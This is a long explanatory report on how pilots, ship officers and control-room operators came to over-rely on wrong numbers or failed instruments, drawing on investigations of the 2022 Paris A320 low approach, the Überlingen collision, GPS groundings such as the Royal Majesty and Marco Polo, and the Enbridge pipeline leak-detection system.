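The controllers who misled Flight 603 and F-HJAV repeated an error that began in the aircraft, but controllers also make their own errors. In May 2022, a controller in Paris gave an Airbus crew the wrong pressure setting for their altimeters, and the aircraft came within 6 feet of the ground. Twenty years earlier, a controller in Zurich told a Russian crew to descend while a computer on board was commanding a climb, and 71 people died. Both crews received instructions, which carry more force than advice, but international rules still leave the captain responsible for avoiding a collision.

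### An approach that depends on one number

Air pressure at sea level changes with the weather, so before landing pilots have to set their altimeters to the current local value, known as QNH. Near the ground, an error of one hectopascal changes the altitude reading by about 28 feet. If pilots enter 1011 when the correct value is 1001, the altimeter reads about 280 feet too high, so an aircraft that seems to be at the right altitude is about 280 feet too low.

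The usual instrument landing system guides aircraft down a radio beam from the ground, so a wrong altimeter setting does not move the path. On 23 May 2022 that system was out of service for runway 27R at Paris–Charles de Gaulle, and crews were flying satellite approaches instead. The version available to one Airbus A320, registered 9H-EMU, used satellites for left-right guidance and the altimeter for vertical guidance. According to BEA's *Serious incident to the AIRBUS A320 registered 9H-EMU* (2024), the flight computer defines the descent path as a series of altitudes and uses the same altimeter to measure how far the aircraft has strayed from it. A wrong setting therefore shifts the whole path while the deviation pointer stays centred.

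The crew's routine check had the same weakness. At every nautical mile, the co-pilot compared the altimeter reading with the altitude printed on the chart. The two matched each time because the autopilot was steering the aircraft so that the altimeter reading followed the chart.

### The wrong figure and the right one

Before they began their descent from cruise, both pilots had noted the correct setting, 1001, from the airport's recorded information broadcast. At 13:32 local time the approach controller cleared them to 6,000 feet and gave the setting as 1011, which the co-pilot read back. Two minutes later she gave 1011 again, and he repeated it. Reading back an instruction catches mishearing but does little to catch a controller's mistake, because the pilot repeats the number as the controller gave it.

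She then gave 1011 to an easyJet crew, who answered with the correct figure, 1001, but she did not notice the difference. She gave the correct figure to an Air France crew in French, which the A320's pilots did not speak, and then twice in English to other crews while the A320 was still on the frequency. She later suggested that she might have confused the setting with the flight's call sign, Red Nose 4311, and that the sound of "1011" had then stayed in her mind.

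The captain told investigators that he tended to trust a controller's figure because it was newer than the one from the broadcast. The co-pilot liked to compare the two but thought he had not had time in the bad weather. The airline's procedures did not require the comparison.

Pressure seldom changes quickly enough to support the captain's reasoning. For the investigation, the French weather service analysed 38.9 million airport weather reports from 2022. In 99.77% of them, the pressure had changed by no more than 1 hectopascal over half an hour. About 2,700 showed a change of 5 or more, but only 8% of those changes were real, or about one in every 180,000 reports. The rest came from human error or failed sensors, with a cluster of errors around 10 and 20 hectopascals. A difference of 10 hectopascals between a recent broadcast and the controller's figure therefore almost certainly meant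 that one of them was wrong. The crew could not tell which from the difference alone, but they could have asked which was correct.

### Six feet above the ground

The A320 descended through cloud and heavy rain with its windshield wipers at full speed. The recorded data show that the crew's understanding of their situation was far from accurate.

| Local time | Distance to runway (nautical miles) | Altitude displayed (feet) | Actual altitude (feet) | Height by radio altimeter (feet) | Event |
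|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:40:49 | 3.1 | 1,395 | 1,123 | 837 | The aircraft is ready for landing |
| 13:41:32 | 1.5 | 919 | 645 | 239 | An alarm sounds in the control tower |
| 13:41:41 | 1.2 | 811 | 537 | 122 | The controller begins his warning |
| 13:41:47 | 1.0 | 735 | 461 | 52 | The captain pulls the nose up |
| 13:41:50 | 0.9 | 679 | 405 | 6 | Lowest point |

At a displayed altitude of about 800 feet, the crew had to see the runway or climb away. They did not see it and climbed, which saved the 178 people on board. The aircraft's lowest point was outside the airport boundary. Neither pilot realized how low they had been. When the airline's chief pilot called the captain two days later about an investigation, the captain did not understand why there was one.

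The crew had one instrument that the setting could not affect, the radio altimeter. When they reached their minimum altitude, it showed 122 feet instead of about 400. Its digits had turned amber, and a synthetic voice was calling out heights. The pilots remembered only the calls at 2,500 and 1,000 feet. Tests found no fault in the computers that produce the calls. But when the investigators replayed the approach in a simulator, qualified A320 pilots did not always notice or remember every call, even though the session was held to check the calls. This makes the crew's account believable. Their procedures included the radio altimeter in their scan but did not specify how low a reading should make them act.

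The cockpit's terrain warning never sounded. Such systems have a silent zone around each runway to prevent false alarms on normal landings. The software on this aircraft dated from 1998, and its silent zone extended 1.9 nautical miles from the runway. The altimeter setting would have had to be wrong by 23 hectopascals to trigger a warning. Honeywell, the manufacturer, estimated that its 2003 software with satellite positioning would have given a warning 15 seconds before the lowest point. Airlines were not required to upgrade, and about 1,600 Airbus and Boeing aircraft still had equipment with the same limitation.

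The tower had better altitude information than the pilots. A transponder reports altitude on a standard pressure setting, whatever the pilots have entered, and computers on the ground then apply the local pressure. Transponder altitude had misled Flight 603, but here it was a good check on the error because the A320's pressure sensors were working and only the setting was wrong.

The tower's alarm sounded 18 seconds before the aircraft reached its lowest point. The controller responded nine seconds later, asking whether the crew were okay and could see the runway. He did not tell them to check their altitude or to climb. Neither pilot remembered hearing him. Several controllers told the BEA that they did not know the standard response to this alarm, which seldom concerned aircraft they were handling.

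### The second approach

As the A320 climbed away, the tower controller gave the crew the correct setting of 1001. The co-pilot read back 1011, and nobody noticed. While circling for another attempt, the aircraft flew level at what its crew believed was 5,000 feet, but it was about 280 feet too low. The approach controller did not mention the setting because she assumed the crew already had it. She could have pressed a button to display the aircraft's altitude corrected for local pressure, but she did not normally use it.

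The second approach followed the same low path. The alarm sounded in the tower again, this time with the aircraft 3.1 nautical miles from the runway, and a different controller asked whether the crew were okay. The co-pilot answered that they were well established on the path and could see. His instruments wrongly showed the aircraft on the correct path, but fortunately it had come out of the cloud more than 600 feet above the ground, and the captain corrected the path by eye.

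Even then, nobody connected the two alarms with the altimeters. The captain thought the tower might have a technical problem, and the co-pilot had never heard of its low-altitude alarm. The approach controller assumed something was wrong with the aircraft.

### The BEA's causes and recommendations

In its summary of the findings, the BEA accepted that people will sometimes pass on a wrong number, and put much of the blame on procedures and equipment that could not catch the mistake. It listed four more reasons why the aircraft came so close to the ground: the tower had not switched on the approach lights, there was no warning in the cockpit, the tower's alarm came late, and the controller responded to it slowly and inadequately, partly because of a lack of training.

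The danger was already known. European guidance from 2009 had called for controllers to confirm the setting before this type of approach, but regulators dropped that requirement when they replaced the guidance with other rules. In 2010 Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, drafted but never formally published a safety study that proposed a reminder from the tower and the use of the radio altimeter to detect a wrong setting.

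The BEA made six recommendations to the airport's air traffic service and the airline in July 2022, and six more with its final report in 2024. The later ones covered controllers' training for low-altitude alarms, ground systems that detect wrong settings, cockpit terrain warnings, the air navigation service's safety management and a reassessment of the risk from wrong settings. The last concerned a European regulation that will end most ordinary instrument landing system approaches in June 2030. Satellites can also provide vertical guidance that does not depend on the altimeter setting, but in early 2023 only 3% of aircraft on scheduled services in Europe had the equipment to use it. If nothing changed, the BEA expected safety to decline substantially as more flights came to rely on the altimeter.

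Some airlines already had a much cheaper safeguard, which was to require crews to compare the controller's figure with another source before entering it. Once both pilots had entered the same wrong figure, almost everything they normally looked at was consistent with it.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

At Überlingen, the controller's instructions plainly conflicted with those from the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system, and the crew talked about it. The Tupolev, a Tu-154M, was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Shortly before midnight they were approaching each other at right angles over southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet and controlled by Zurich.

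The Zurich controller was himself working with impaired instruments, because technicians were modifying the centre's systems that night. The German accident investigation, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reports that his radar was in a fallback mode that did not automatically match flight plans to aircraft or give the visual conflict warning that normally appears two minutes ahead. The main telephone lines to neighbouring centres were off, and the backup had a fault. His only qualified colleague had gone to rest, a habit that management had tolerated for years. He was covering two workstations and tried seven times to telephone Friedrichshafen airport about a delayed arrival.

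Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose equipment was working, received a conflict warning two minutes before the collision. They tried eleven times to telephone Zurich but could not get through. An alarm sounded in the Zurich control room 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody there heard it.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that reads the transponders of nearby aircraft. It first warns the crew of traffic and then, if the danger grows, commands a climb or descent. The two aircraft's systems coordinate their commands so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

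TCAS announced traffic in both cockpits at 23:34:42 local time. Seven seconds later, the controller told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. As they began descending, their TCAS commanded a climb, and the Boeing's commanded a descent. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the command to climb, but the instructor in charge of the flight replied that the controller "is guiding us down".

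The controller could not see the TCAS commands because no data link sent them to the ground. He repeated his instruction and told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right, although it was to their left. Learmount suggested in FlightGlobal that the repetition may have confirmed the crew in their decision. The Boeing's crew told Zurich that they were following a TCAS command to descend, but the controller did not hear them. The Tupolev's TCAS called for a steeper climb eight seconds before the two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

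Unlike the A320's pilots, these crews had good visibility, more than 10 kilometers under a starlit sky. But there was no moon, and it is hard to judge another aircraft's relative height from its lights in the dark. The Tupolev's navigator thought the other aircraft would pass beneath them.

The controller's instruction to descend came too late to guarantee the required separation, but the Tupolev would still have passed about 1,100 feet below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. Eurocontrol's simulations showed that the TCAS commands would also have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had obeyed them. Instead, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

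### Conflicting rules

The Tupolev crew's choice is easier to understand given the mixed guidance in the documents available to them. Their flight manual described visual lookout and the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions, with TCAS as an additional aid, but elsewhere prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS command. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicted with a controller's clearance.

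International rules were also inconsistent. One document from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, warned that pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS command, while another let pilots use their best judgment. European training guidance from 1998 stated plainly that TCAS came first in a conflict. The Boeing's crew had practised TCAS responses in a simulator, but the Tupolev's crew had not, and according to their airline they had never encountered a real TCAS event.

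The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller did not notice the conflict in time, and the Tupolev crew followed his instruction even though it contradicted the TCAS command. The BFU also found underlying causes. The rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and Skyguide, the Swiss air navigation company, had failed to keep its workstations staffed at night. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

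Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937* notes that ICAO has since given TCAS priority, so pilots now follow TCAS commands over a controller's instructions.

Much of the benefit of such a rule comes from having everyone follow the same source. Suppose a controller tells one aircraft to climb and another to descend, while TCAS commands the reverse. If each crew independently follows TCAS with probability $p$, the chance that both aircraft move in the same direction is

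$$2p(1-p).$$

The chance that two crews follow different sources is 50% if crews are evenly divided between TCAS and the controller, 18% if nine in ten follow TCAS, and about 2% if 99 in 100 do. The figures are the same if the controller is the favored source, so a firm rule to follow either one would reduce this danger.

Crews have good reasons to prefer TCAS to a controller's instructions. It recalculates the conflict every second, whereas the Zurich radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds. It also gives both crews coordinated commands at once, without waiting for a busy controller to notice the problem.

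A priority rule would not have helped in Paris. The controller's mistake had made the altimeter reading wrong, so the crew had no conflicting commands to choose between. They needed to compare the two altimeter settings before entering one.

### When the onboard system is wrong

Crews who must obey TCAS are also exposed to its faults. Airliners carry only one TCAS computer, so the crew cannot check it against a second. TCAS takes its own aircraft's altitude from the air data computer and the other aircraft's altitude from that aircraft's transponder, and either altitude may be wrong.

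Suppose one aircraft is at 35,000 feet but its air data computer reads 36,100, while another is correctly reporting 36,000. Both TCAS computers will place the first aircraft 100 feet above the second, when it is really 1,000 feet below. They could then command the lower aircraft to climb and the higher one to descend, towards each other. Giving the controller priority would not solve this, because the controller's screen shows the same false altitude.

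Obeying TCAS can also be dangerous when it is working as designed. The Boeing's crew followed its commands to descend and then to descend faster, while the Tupolev was also descending. TCAS can reverse its commands if the situation changes, but the version on board did not do so. Eurocontrol found that a modification developed before the accident would have reversed them, which would have prevented the collision if the Boeing's crew had responded. Strictly obeying TCAS is therefore safe for one crew only if the software reacts when the other crew disobey.

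One answer is to allow exceptions. American guidance from 2001 let pilots disregard a command if following it would endanger the flight, or if they had definitely seen the other aircraft and could be sure of missing it. But the navigator's mistake at Überlingen shows how unreliable visual judgment can be at night. A broad exception would also bring back the original problem, because neither crew could count on the other to obey its command.

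It is safer to deal with a doubtful altitude before two aircraft meet. Under the French rule, controllers ask a pilot with a suspect altimeter to stop transmitting altitude, which prevents TCAS from calculating a command from a false figure. This also removes some protection because, according to the Tupolev's manual, TCAS cannot command an avoiding manoeuvre against an aircraft that transmits no altitude, and above 18,000 feet does not display it at all. Controllers then have to keep other traffic clear by horizontal distance alone.

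## Ships that followed a failed or false satellite position

Out of sight of land, a ship's officers depend heavily on satellite navigation. GPS, the American system, is the best known of several systems collectively called GNSS. The electronic chart, the autopilot, the radar and the ship's own radio broadcasts may all take their position from one receiver on the bridge, so an error in that receiver can make them all wrong at once. An aircraft's altimeter and transponder can share one air data computer in much the same way.

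### From one receiver to every screen

A GPS receiver times radio signals from at least four satellites. Three of the resulting distances fix a point in space, and the fourth corrects the receiver's clock. The receiver sends the position by cable to the other equipment.

The electronic chart (ECDIS) shows the ship on a digital map of the coast and seabed. An autopilot can hold the ship on a planned track by steering to remove any difference between the reported position and the track, which normally corrects for wind and current. If the reported position is wrong, the autopilot keeps the false position on the track and steers the real ship off it. The radar measures the distance and direction of land, buoys and other ships without the satellite receiver, but it needs the receiver's position to overlay the planned route and charted buoys on the echoes. A transponder called AIS broadcasts the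 position to nearby ships and to shore stations, where staff may warn a ship that is heading for shallow water.

When a receiver loses the satellite signal, it or the equipment connected to it may switch to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position, the heading from the gyrocompass and the speed from the ship's log. The result looks like any other position on the screen, but it doesn't properly account for wind and current, so its error grows. An unnoticed sideways drift of half a knot moves a ship 12 nautical miles in a day.

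### The Royal Majesty, 1995

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces what followed to a GPS antenna cable that had separated at its connector. The cable lay loose on the roof of the bridge, where people could kick it or trip over it, and someone had painted over it at least twice. The receiver first lost the satellites 52 minutes after departure, recovered briefly, and then lost them for good at 13:12.

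The ship ran aground on a shoal east of Nantucket Island at 22:25 the next evening, about 17 miles west of where its officers thought it was. It had sailed on estimated positions for more than 33 hours, drifting sideways at an average of about half a knot. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The receiver signaled the change by chirping for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch, and displaying "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high. SOL meant that it had no satellite solution, and DR stood for dead reckoning. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console. It could also have triggered a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The officers knew what the letters meant and copied the coordinates from that screen onto a paper chart every hour, but all of them testified that they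 had not seen the letters.

The receiver also marked its data as invalid. Raytheon, which built the receiver, expected other equipment to check whether each position was marked valid. STN Atlas, which built the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank or unchanging positions, so it had not programmed the autopilot to read the mark. The industry's data standard had no agreed way for such a receiver to indicate that it was using dead reckoning.

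Another safeguard failed. The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded an alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 meters. But once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same gyrocompass and speed log, so they stayed almost identical however far the ship drifted.

The officers had some reason to trust this alarm. In earlier GPS failures, the map on the radar had jumped about and the alarm had usually sounded. On this voyage, the map stayed steady and the alarm did not sound. The NTSB concluded that the crew had come to rely on the alarm, which was meant as a backup, instead of checking the receiver.

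The hourly plots on the paper chart looked like a manual check of the GPS receiver, but they used its positions and so could not reveal its error. The ship also had an independent Loran-C receiver, which used radio stations on land and was accurate near the American coast. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found the Loran position about a mile to the southeast. This is difficult to reconcile with the rest of the evidence, because by then the ship was probably more than ten miles off its track, and a working Loran receiver would have placed it to the west. After the grounding, the Loran showed the correct position. The second officer said he did not use it to check the GPS.

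During the last four hours, the officers had several signs that they were in the wrong place.

| Local time | Evidence | Response on the bridge | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | A radar echo where the first buoy of the Boston traffic lane should be | The chief officer took it for that buoy, which he could not see because of glare from the sun | A different buoy, about 15 miles away |
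| After 20:30 | High red lights to the left, reported by lookouts | The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing | Radio towers on Nantucket, normally out of sight from the lane |
| 20:42 | A fishing boat calls a cruise ship by radio, giving the ship's true position | No known action | The fishermen had seen a large ship where such ships seldom went |
| 21:45 | No sign of the second buoy | The second officer told the captain he had seen it | The ship was not in the lane |
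| After 22:10 | Blue and white water ahead, reported by a lookout | The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing | Probably shallow water |

The first mistake was bad luck, because an echo appeared at the expected time, distance and direction, and only a clear view of the buoy would have exposed the coincidence. The second is harder to excuse. The second officer said he reported the buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought the radar might have missed it. His report also deprived the captain of a warning. The captain had asked about both buoys to check the ship's progress, and when told that his officers had found them, he saw no need to check the position himself.

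Nobody on the bridge checked the depth of the water. The depth alarm should have been set to sound with less than 3 meters under the keel, but it was still set to zero, the setting used in harbor. With the normal setting, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

Visibility was at least 10 miles and almost everything except the antenna was working, so the officers' own eyes and instruments were barely impaired. This was clearly over-reliance by the definition used earlier. The second officer could also have checked easily, since switching the radar from its 6-mile range to 12 miles would have shown him Nantucket.

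No shore station was tracking the ship, since AIS did not come into use until the early 2000s. The US Coast Guard station at Woods Hole recorded the fishermen's radio calls, but they did not sound urgent and were mixed with conversation in Portuguese. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer had not responded to the calls. It was more critical of the equipment, which could not compare the GPS and Loran positions. It concluded that equipment with this comparison and an alarm might have prevented the accident.

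### The Marco Polo, 2023

The ferry *Marco Polo* had more modern equipment, and its alarms did sound. It left Trelleborg in southern Sweden late on 21 October 2023, bound for Karlshamn with 75 people on board. At 02:00 the clock in one of its two GPS receivers jumped back to March 2004. GPS satellites restart their week count every 1,024 weeks, and old software can then get the date wrong. According to *MARCO POLO* (2025), by the Swedish accident investigators SHK, an update would have prevented the fault, but the manuals did not mention the need for one, and no rule required anyone to check.

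The ECDIS and both radars rejected the misdated signal, and alarms sounded on several systems over the next ten minutes. The second officer was just then handing over to the third officer, who had never sailed this route. The second officer knew one receiver had lost its position but saw that the other was working. He assumed the third officer understood the problem, and left the bridge. The crew acknowledged every alarm, but nobody turned the selector switch at the chart table that would have connected the working receiver.

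After the loss, the radar on the left side of the bridge showed no position, while the ECDIS and the other radar switched to dead reckoning. The only lasting signs of this on the ECDIS were some yellow markings and the words "Auto Manual DR" in a side panel. The radar beside it showed the coordinates in red, with "Dead Reckoned" written underneath.

The lookout, who was studying to become an officer, told the third officer that the left-hand radar showed no position. The third officer could see a position on the screens in front of him and decided that only that radar was faulty. The blank field was the most accurate of the three displays, but it made the radar look broken. Someone restarted that radar four times, and it was off for half an hour.

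The ferry turned north at about 03:00. The ECDIS showed the ferry drifting two degrees to the right, but it was drifting two or three degrees to the left. At 17 knots, a combined error of four to five degrees shifts a ship sideways by 1.2 to 1.5 miles an hour. The planned route passed 0.8 miles east of the island of Hanö, but shortly after 05:00 the ferry passed west of it, through the sound between the island and the mainland.

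Unlike the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, this crew could see very little outside, as the weather station on Hanö recorded visibility of less than 200 meters. Radar can detect a 58-meter-high island through fog, however, and the recorded image from the left-hand radar shows land on both sides of the ship. The echo sounder, which would have measured the depth, was off.

At 05:13 the ferry struck a shoal. It shook for about 20 seconds and slowed from 17 knots to 9 before sliding into deeper water. The captain came to the bridge and looked at the ECDIS, which showed the ship on its planned route. The crew logged the vibrations at a position northeast of Hanö, where the ship had never been. Alarms then indicated that several tanks were overfilling, which can happen when the sea enters through a damaged hull. The captain ordered a new heading towards the harbor entrance. The heading would have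 been sensible if the displayed position had been correct, but it led straight to another shoal, where the ship got stuck at 05:24.

The crew still did not doubt the chart. The ECDIS now showed the ship drifting slowly over 30 meters of water, so the captain concluded that the propellers had stopped driving it. When he called the Swedish rescue coordination centre an hour after the second grounding, the operator looked up the ship's AIS track and told him that he seemed to be on a shoal. The captain replied that the ECDIS showed deep water. He recognized the error only during a second call, which began at 06:49, when the operator asked him to check the position on a paper chart.

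The operator on shore had better information than the captain because the AIS transponder was connected to the ferry's other receiver, which worked correctly throughout. The fault therefore did not affect the operator's advice, but the captain at first gave that advice too little weight because he relied too heavily on the ECDIS.

A shore station could therefore have seen the ferry leave its route well before it struck the first shoal, but nobody had the job of watching. Sweden's traffic monitoring service covers about 10% of the coast and does not include Hanö Bay. According to SHK, 43% of the country's collisions and groundings of commercial ships between 1985 and 2020 happened outside the monitored areas. That figure doesn't measure how much monitoring helps, since busy and difficult waters are the most likely to be monitored.

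Nobody was injured, but between 49 and 81 cubic meters of heavy fuel oil leaked into the bay. SHK blamed inadequate procedures for navigating after losing GPS, and the crew's reliance on a single method. It also criticized the training. The captain and the third officer had learned to use this model of ECDIS from a three-page checklist on board. Some of the crew believed that paper charts were the main way to navigate, although nobody had marked a position on one that night. The company has since fitted receivers that switch over automatically when one fails.

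### Bond Reef, 2022

On a clear night in May 2022, the bulk carrier *Rosco Poplar* came within 200 meters of a reef while entering the Great Barrier Reef through Hydrographers Passage. A local pilot who had made the passage 1,684 times was directing the steering. The ship had three GPS receivers, but there was no alarm about its position.

A selector switch on the bridge let only one of the three receivers supply the other equipment. According to ATSB's *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar, off Bond Reef, Hydrographers Passage, Queensland* (2024), that receiver fed both ECDIS units, both radars, the AIS transponder and the voyage recorder. The box that distributed the signal had inputs for two receivers, but the installers had split one cable and plugged it into both.

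Sometime between 02:18 and 02:35, the receiver began giving false positions. The manufacturer thought an internal antenna fault was the likely cause, but technicians replaced the equipment before investigators could examine it. The error was about 1,000 meters by 02:52 and 1,704 meters by 03:11. The displays kept showing the ship on its planned track because the pilot was correcting the heading to keep it there, and each correction took the ship closer to the reef.

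The ship's receiver sent a misleading indication of how far its position could be trusted. This value, called horizontal dilution of precision, describes how strongly the arrangement of the satellites in the sky magnifies measurement errors. Low values are good, and anything above 4 caused an alert. Before the fault, when the position was accurate, the value moved between 1 and 7, and alerts appeared on the radars. At 02:17:40 it dropped to 1 and stayed there for almost 55 minutes, although the position was now inaccurate.

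The crew and pilot checked the position, but their checks depended on the same receiver. The pilot had brought a portable unit with its own GPS receiver and compared it with the ECDIS. But when he plugged it into the ship's AIS socket, it displayed the ship's position instead of its own. He believed the two were independent and did not know that the unit had a setting that controlled which position it displayed. Its software could sound an alarm if the two positions differed by more than 100 meters, but only if the user switched that on. At 03:01 the second mate cross-checked the position using the distance and direction of a lighthouse. He took both from the ECDIS, which calculated them from the false position, so the result put the ship on its track.

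The crew could have used the radar to check the satellite position. Another ship, the *Camellia Island*, was a few miles ahead and appeared on the screen both as an echo and as a symbol based on its AIS broadcast. The radar measured the echo's position directly, but the symbol's place on the screen depended on the *Rosco Poplar*'s own position from its receiver. The echo and symbol coincided at 02:18. By 02:35 they had separated, and the gap kept growing. Nobody on the bridge remarked on it. The second mate had spent much of that time typing the route into the radars because the pilot wanted it in every system. The captain and second mate then spent about 20 minutes discussing a disagreement between the displayed headings.

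A navigation light ahead also shone white over safe water and red over dangerous water. The ship had entered the red sector by about 02:56, but the pilot noticed only at 03:11, when he ordered a turn to the right. About a minute later the receiver lost its position altogether and the alarms finally sounded. When the position returned, it had jumped 0.92 miles and put the ship 185 meters from the reef's beacon, compared with a normal clearance of about 1,500 meters. The captain had earlier seen a flashing white light almost directly ahead and assumed it was not the beacon. He did not ask the pilot, the only person there who knew the passage.

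In this case, the shore station could not have noticed the error in time. The ship's AIS transponder had its own GPS sensor but was broadcasting the position from the faulty receiver, so the ship appeared to the traffic service to be on its route. The service had closed four of its five radars by 2017 because AIS seemed reliable enough. The nearest of them would not have helped, since its range was 36 miles and the reef was almost twice as far away. When the position jumped, the service's software produced a grounding alert along with several false images of the ship. The operator took this for a software error and did not call the ship for 17 minutes, by which time it had passed the reef.

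The *Marco Polo* and the *Rosco Poplar* each followed a bad receiver while they had a good one on board. What people ashore could see differed between the two ships because the AIS was not supplied by the same receiver in both cases. A shore operator has no simple way to tell from an AIS symbol which receiver is supplying it.

### Jamming and spoofing

Deliberate interference can produce the same two kinds of failure in many ships or aircraft at once. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so a receiver loses its position and the equipment may fall back on dead reckoning, as on the *Marco Polo*. Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones, and the receiver may go on reporting a wrong position as if it were normal, as on the *Rosco Poplar*. Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, describe a surge in spoofing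 attacks on aircraft. Satellite signals are so weak when they reach the ground that a stronger counterfeit can overpower them. Disrupting them once took the resources of a state, but cheap programmable radios can now do it.

Some receivers can detect an inconsistent signal by a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. Four satellites give only one position, with nothing to check it against. With a fifth, the receiver can leave out each satellite in turn and compare the positions calculated from the remaining four. If one satellite is faulty, these positions differ and the receiver can raise an alarm. This works well against a single bad signal but offers much less protection against a skilled spoofer, who can send a complete set of consistent false signals. Durieux and colleagues point out that the onboard systems may then give no warning, leaving the pilot to detect the attack.

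Interference also makes a second GPS receiver less useful, though one would have helped both the *Marco Polo* and the *Rosco Poplar*. A second receiver provides an independent check against a broken cable or an outdated clock, but not against a false signal that reaches both antennas. A switch that automatically selects the healthier receiver may then select another false position. The ship's AIS broadcast can be false for the same reason, as can those of other ships nearby.

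Interference that affects a whole area leaves evidence outside the ship. No other vessel in the area reported an error at the time of the near-grounding at Bond Reef, which is one reason to doubt that spoofing caused it. After the *Marco Polo* accident, SHK consulted Sweden's network of fixed satellite receivers, which had registered no disturbance in Hanö Bay. Because these receivers don't move, any apparent movement reveals a problem. But no Swedish authority actively monitors GPS to warn its users, and SHK recommended that the government look for ways to reduce the risk of accidents from satellite disruptions.

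Radar, visible landmarks and water depth do not depend on satellites. Parallel indexing, a long-established radar technique, needs no position from any receiver. The navigator draws a line on the radar screen, parallel to the planned course, at the distance at which the ship should pass a fixed object. The object's echo moves along the line while the ship is on track and leaves it if the ship goes off track, whatever the electronic chart shows. The *Rosco Poplar* was supposed to pass 0.8 miles from the Bond Reef beacon, and its error exceeded half a mile about 20 minutes before the near-grounding, so the beacon's echo should have been clearly off the line. The pilot's company required the technique, and its passage plan listed the distances to use.

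### Student pilots and false GPS data

Durieux and colleagues tested how people react when a navigation system gives false information but no warning. They recruited 30 student pilots at a Florida university. Seven were beginners, 14 had a private licence or an instrument rating, and nine had a commercial licence or an instructor rating. Each flew a simulated Cessna 172 through three scenarios in which a program altered the cockpit data but not the view outside.

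The first was a 15-minute flight to an airport in Fort Myers, in which false distances, times and headings led towards a different airport to the south. In the second, on the approach to Tampa in poor weather, a false heading led to the parallel runway and the displayed speed was too high. In the third, the displayed speed fell to 60 knots and then to zero just after take-off, which a pilot could easily mistake for an engine failure.

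The researchers watched where the students looked, timed it with a stopwatch, and noted behavior that might indicate a bias, such as starting the engine failure procedure. They described these notes as exploratory, because a single analyst made them and nobody had validated the categories.

Before the flights, the students rated their confidence in GPS at an average of 4.78 out of 6, compared with 5.59 among professional pilots in an earlier study. The most experienced students were the most confident, but the differences between experience levels were only suggestive ($p = 0.055$). The researchers treated them as meaningful by using a 10% threshold instead of the usual 5%.

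A stronger result was that students who felt they understood the risks of GPS trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.71. This could mean that people who feel informed about a hazard also feel able to handle it, which would be worrying for training that only tells them about it. But the students rated both their awareness and their confidence in the same short questionnaire, so a tendency to give high ratings could produce much of the correlation even if knowledge had no effect on trust.

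The simulator could not falsify the moving map, which made the first scenario easier than a real attack. A student who compared the map with the main display could see the aircraft leaving its route. None of the charts on the *Rosco Poplar* showed the ship's true position. The second and third scenarios were less realistic because the program changed the indicated airspeed. A real Cessna measures airspeed with a pitot tube, so false satellite signals would not alter it. Those two scenarios are better evidence of how pilots deal with conflicting instruments in general than of how they would respond to GPS spoofing.

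## Control rooms: the Enbridge pipeline spill and the 2003 blackout

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* could have checked their position by looking at the radar or listening to their lookouts, but people who run pipelines and power grids from a control room can't see the equipment directly. Remote sensors send them readings over a computer network called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which also carries their commands to pumps, valves and switches. There are too many readings for operators to watch, so software checks them and sounds an alarm when one looks wrong.

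An operator's own readings and the computer's advice therefore depend on much of the same equipment. An independent check usually has to come from outside the control room, such as from a worker at the site or a neighboring company with its own instruments.

### How software finds a leak

Enbridge's Line 6B carried crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. In July 2010 Enbridge controlled it from Edmonton, Alberta, roughly 1,500 miles from Marshall, Michigan, where the pipeline broke. The operator at the Line 6B console also ran three other pipelines.

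The principle of leak detection is simple. Over any period, the oil lost from a section of pipe is

$$L = V_{\text{in}} - V_{\text{out}} - \Delta S,$$

where $V_{\text{in}}$ is the volume pumped in, $V_{\text{out}}$ is the volume that comes out and $\Delta S$ is the increase in the oil stored in the pipe. Meters measure the first two. The third is harder, and Enbridge's software, the Material Balance System, estimated it with a hydraulic model that used pressures and other readings from SCADA.

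NTSB's *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA)* (2012) gives approximate thresholds for the alarms, which went off when the shortfall reached 50 cubic meters (about 13,000 gallons) over five minutes, 100 over 20 minutes or 300 over two hours. These thresholds correspond to losses of 600, 300 and 150 cubic meters an hour, so the five-minute alarm indicated the largest leaks.

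The model assumed that the pipe was full of liquid. If the pressure falls low enough, some of the oil turns to vapor and leaves a gap in the liquid, which pipeline operators call column separation. This tends to happen on high ground, where the pressure is lowest. When the pumps restart, oil fills the gap, so little comes out at the far end. The model doesn't account for the gap, so the missing oil looks like a leak.

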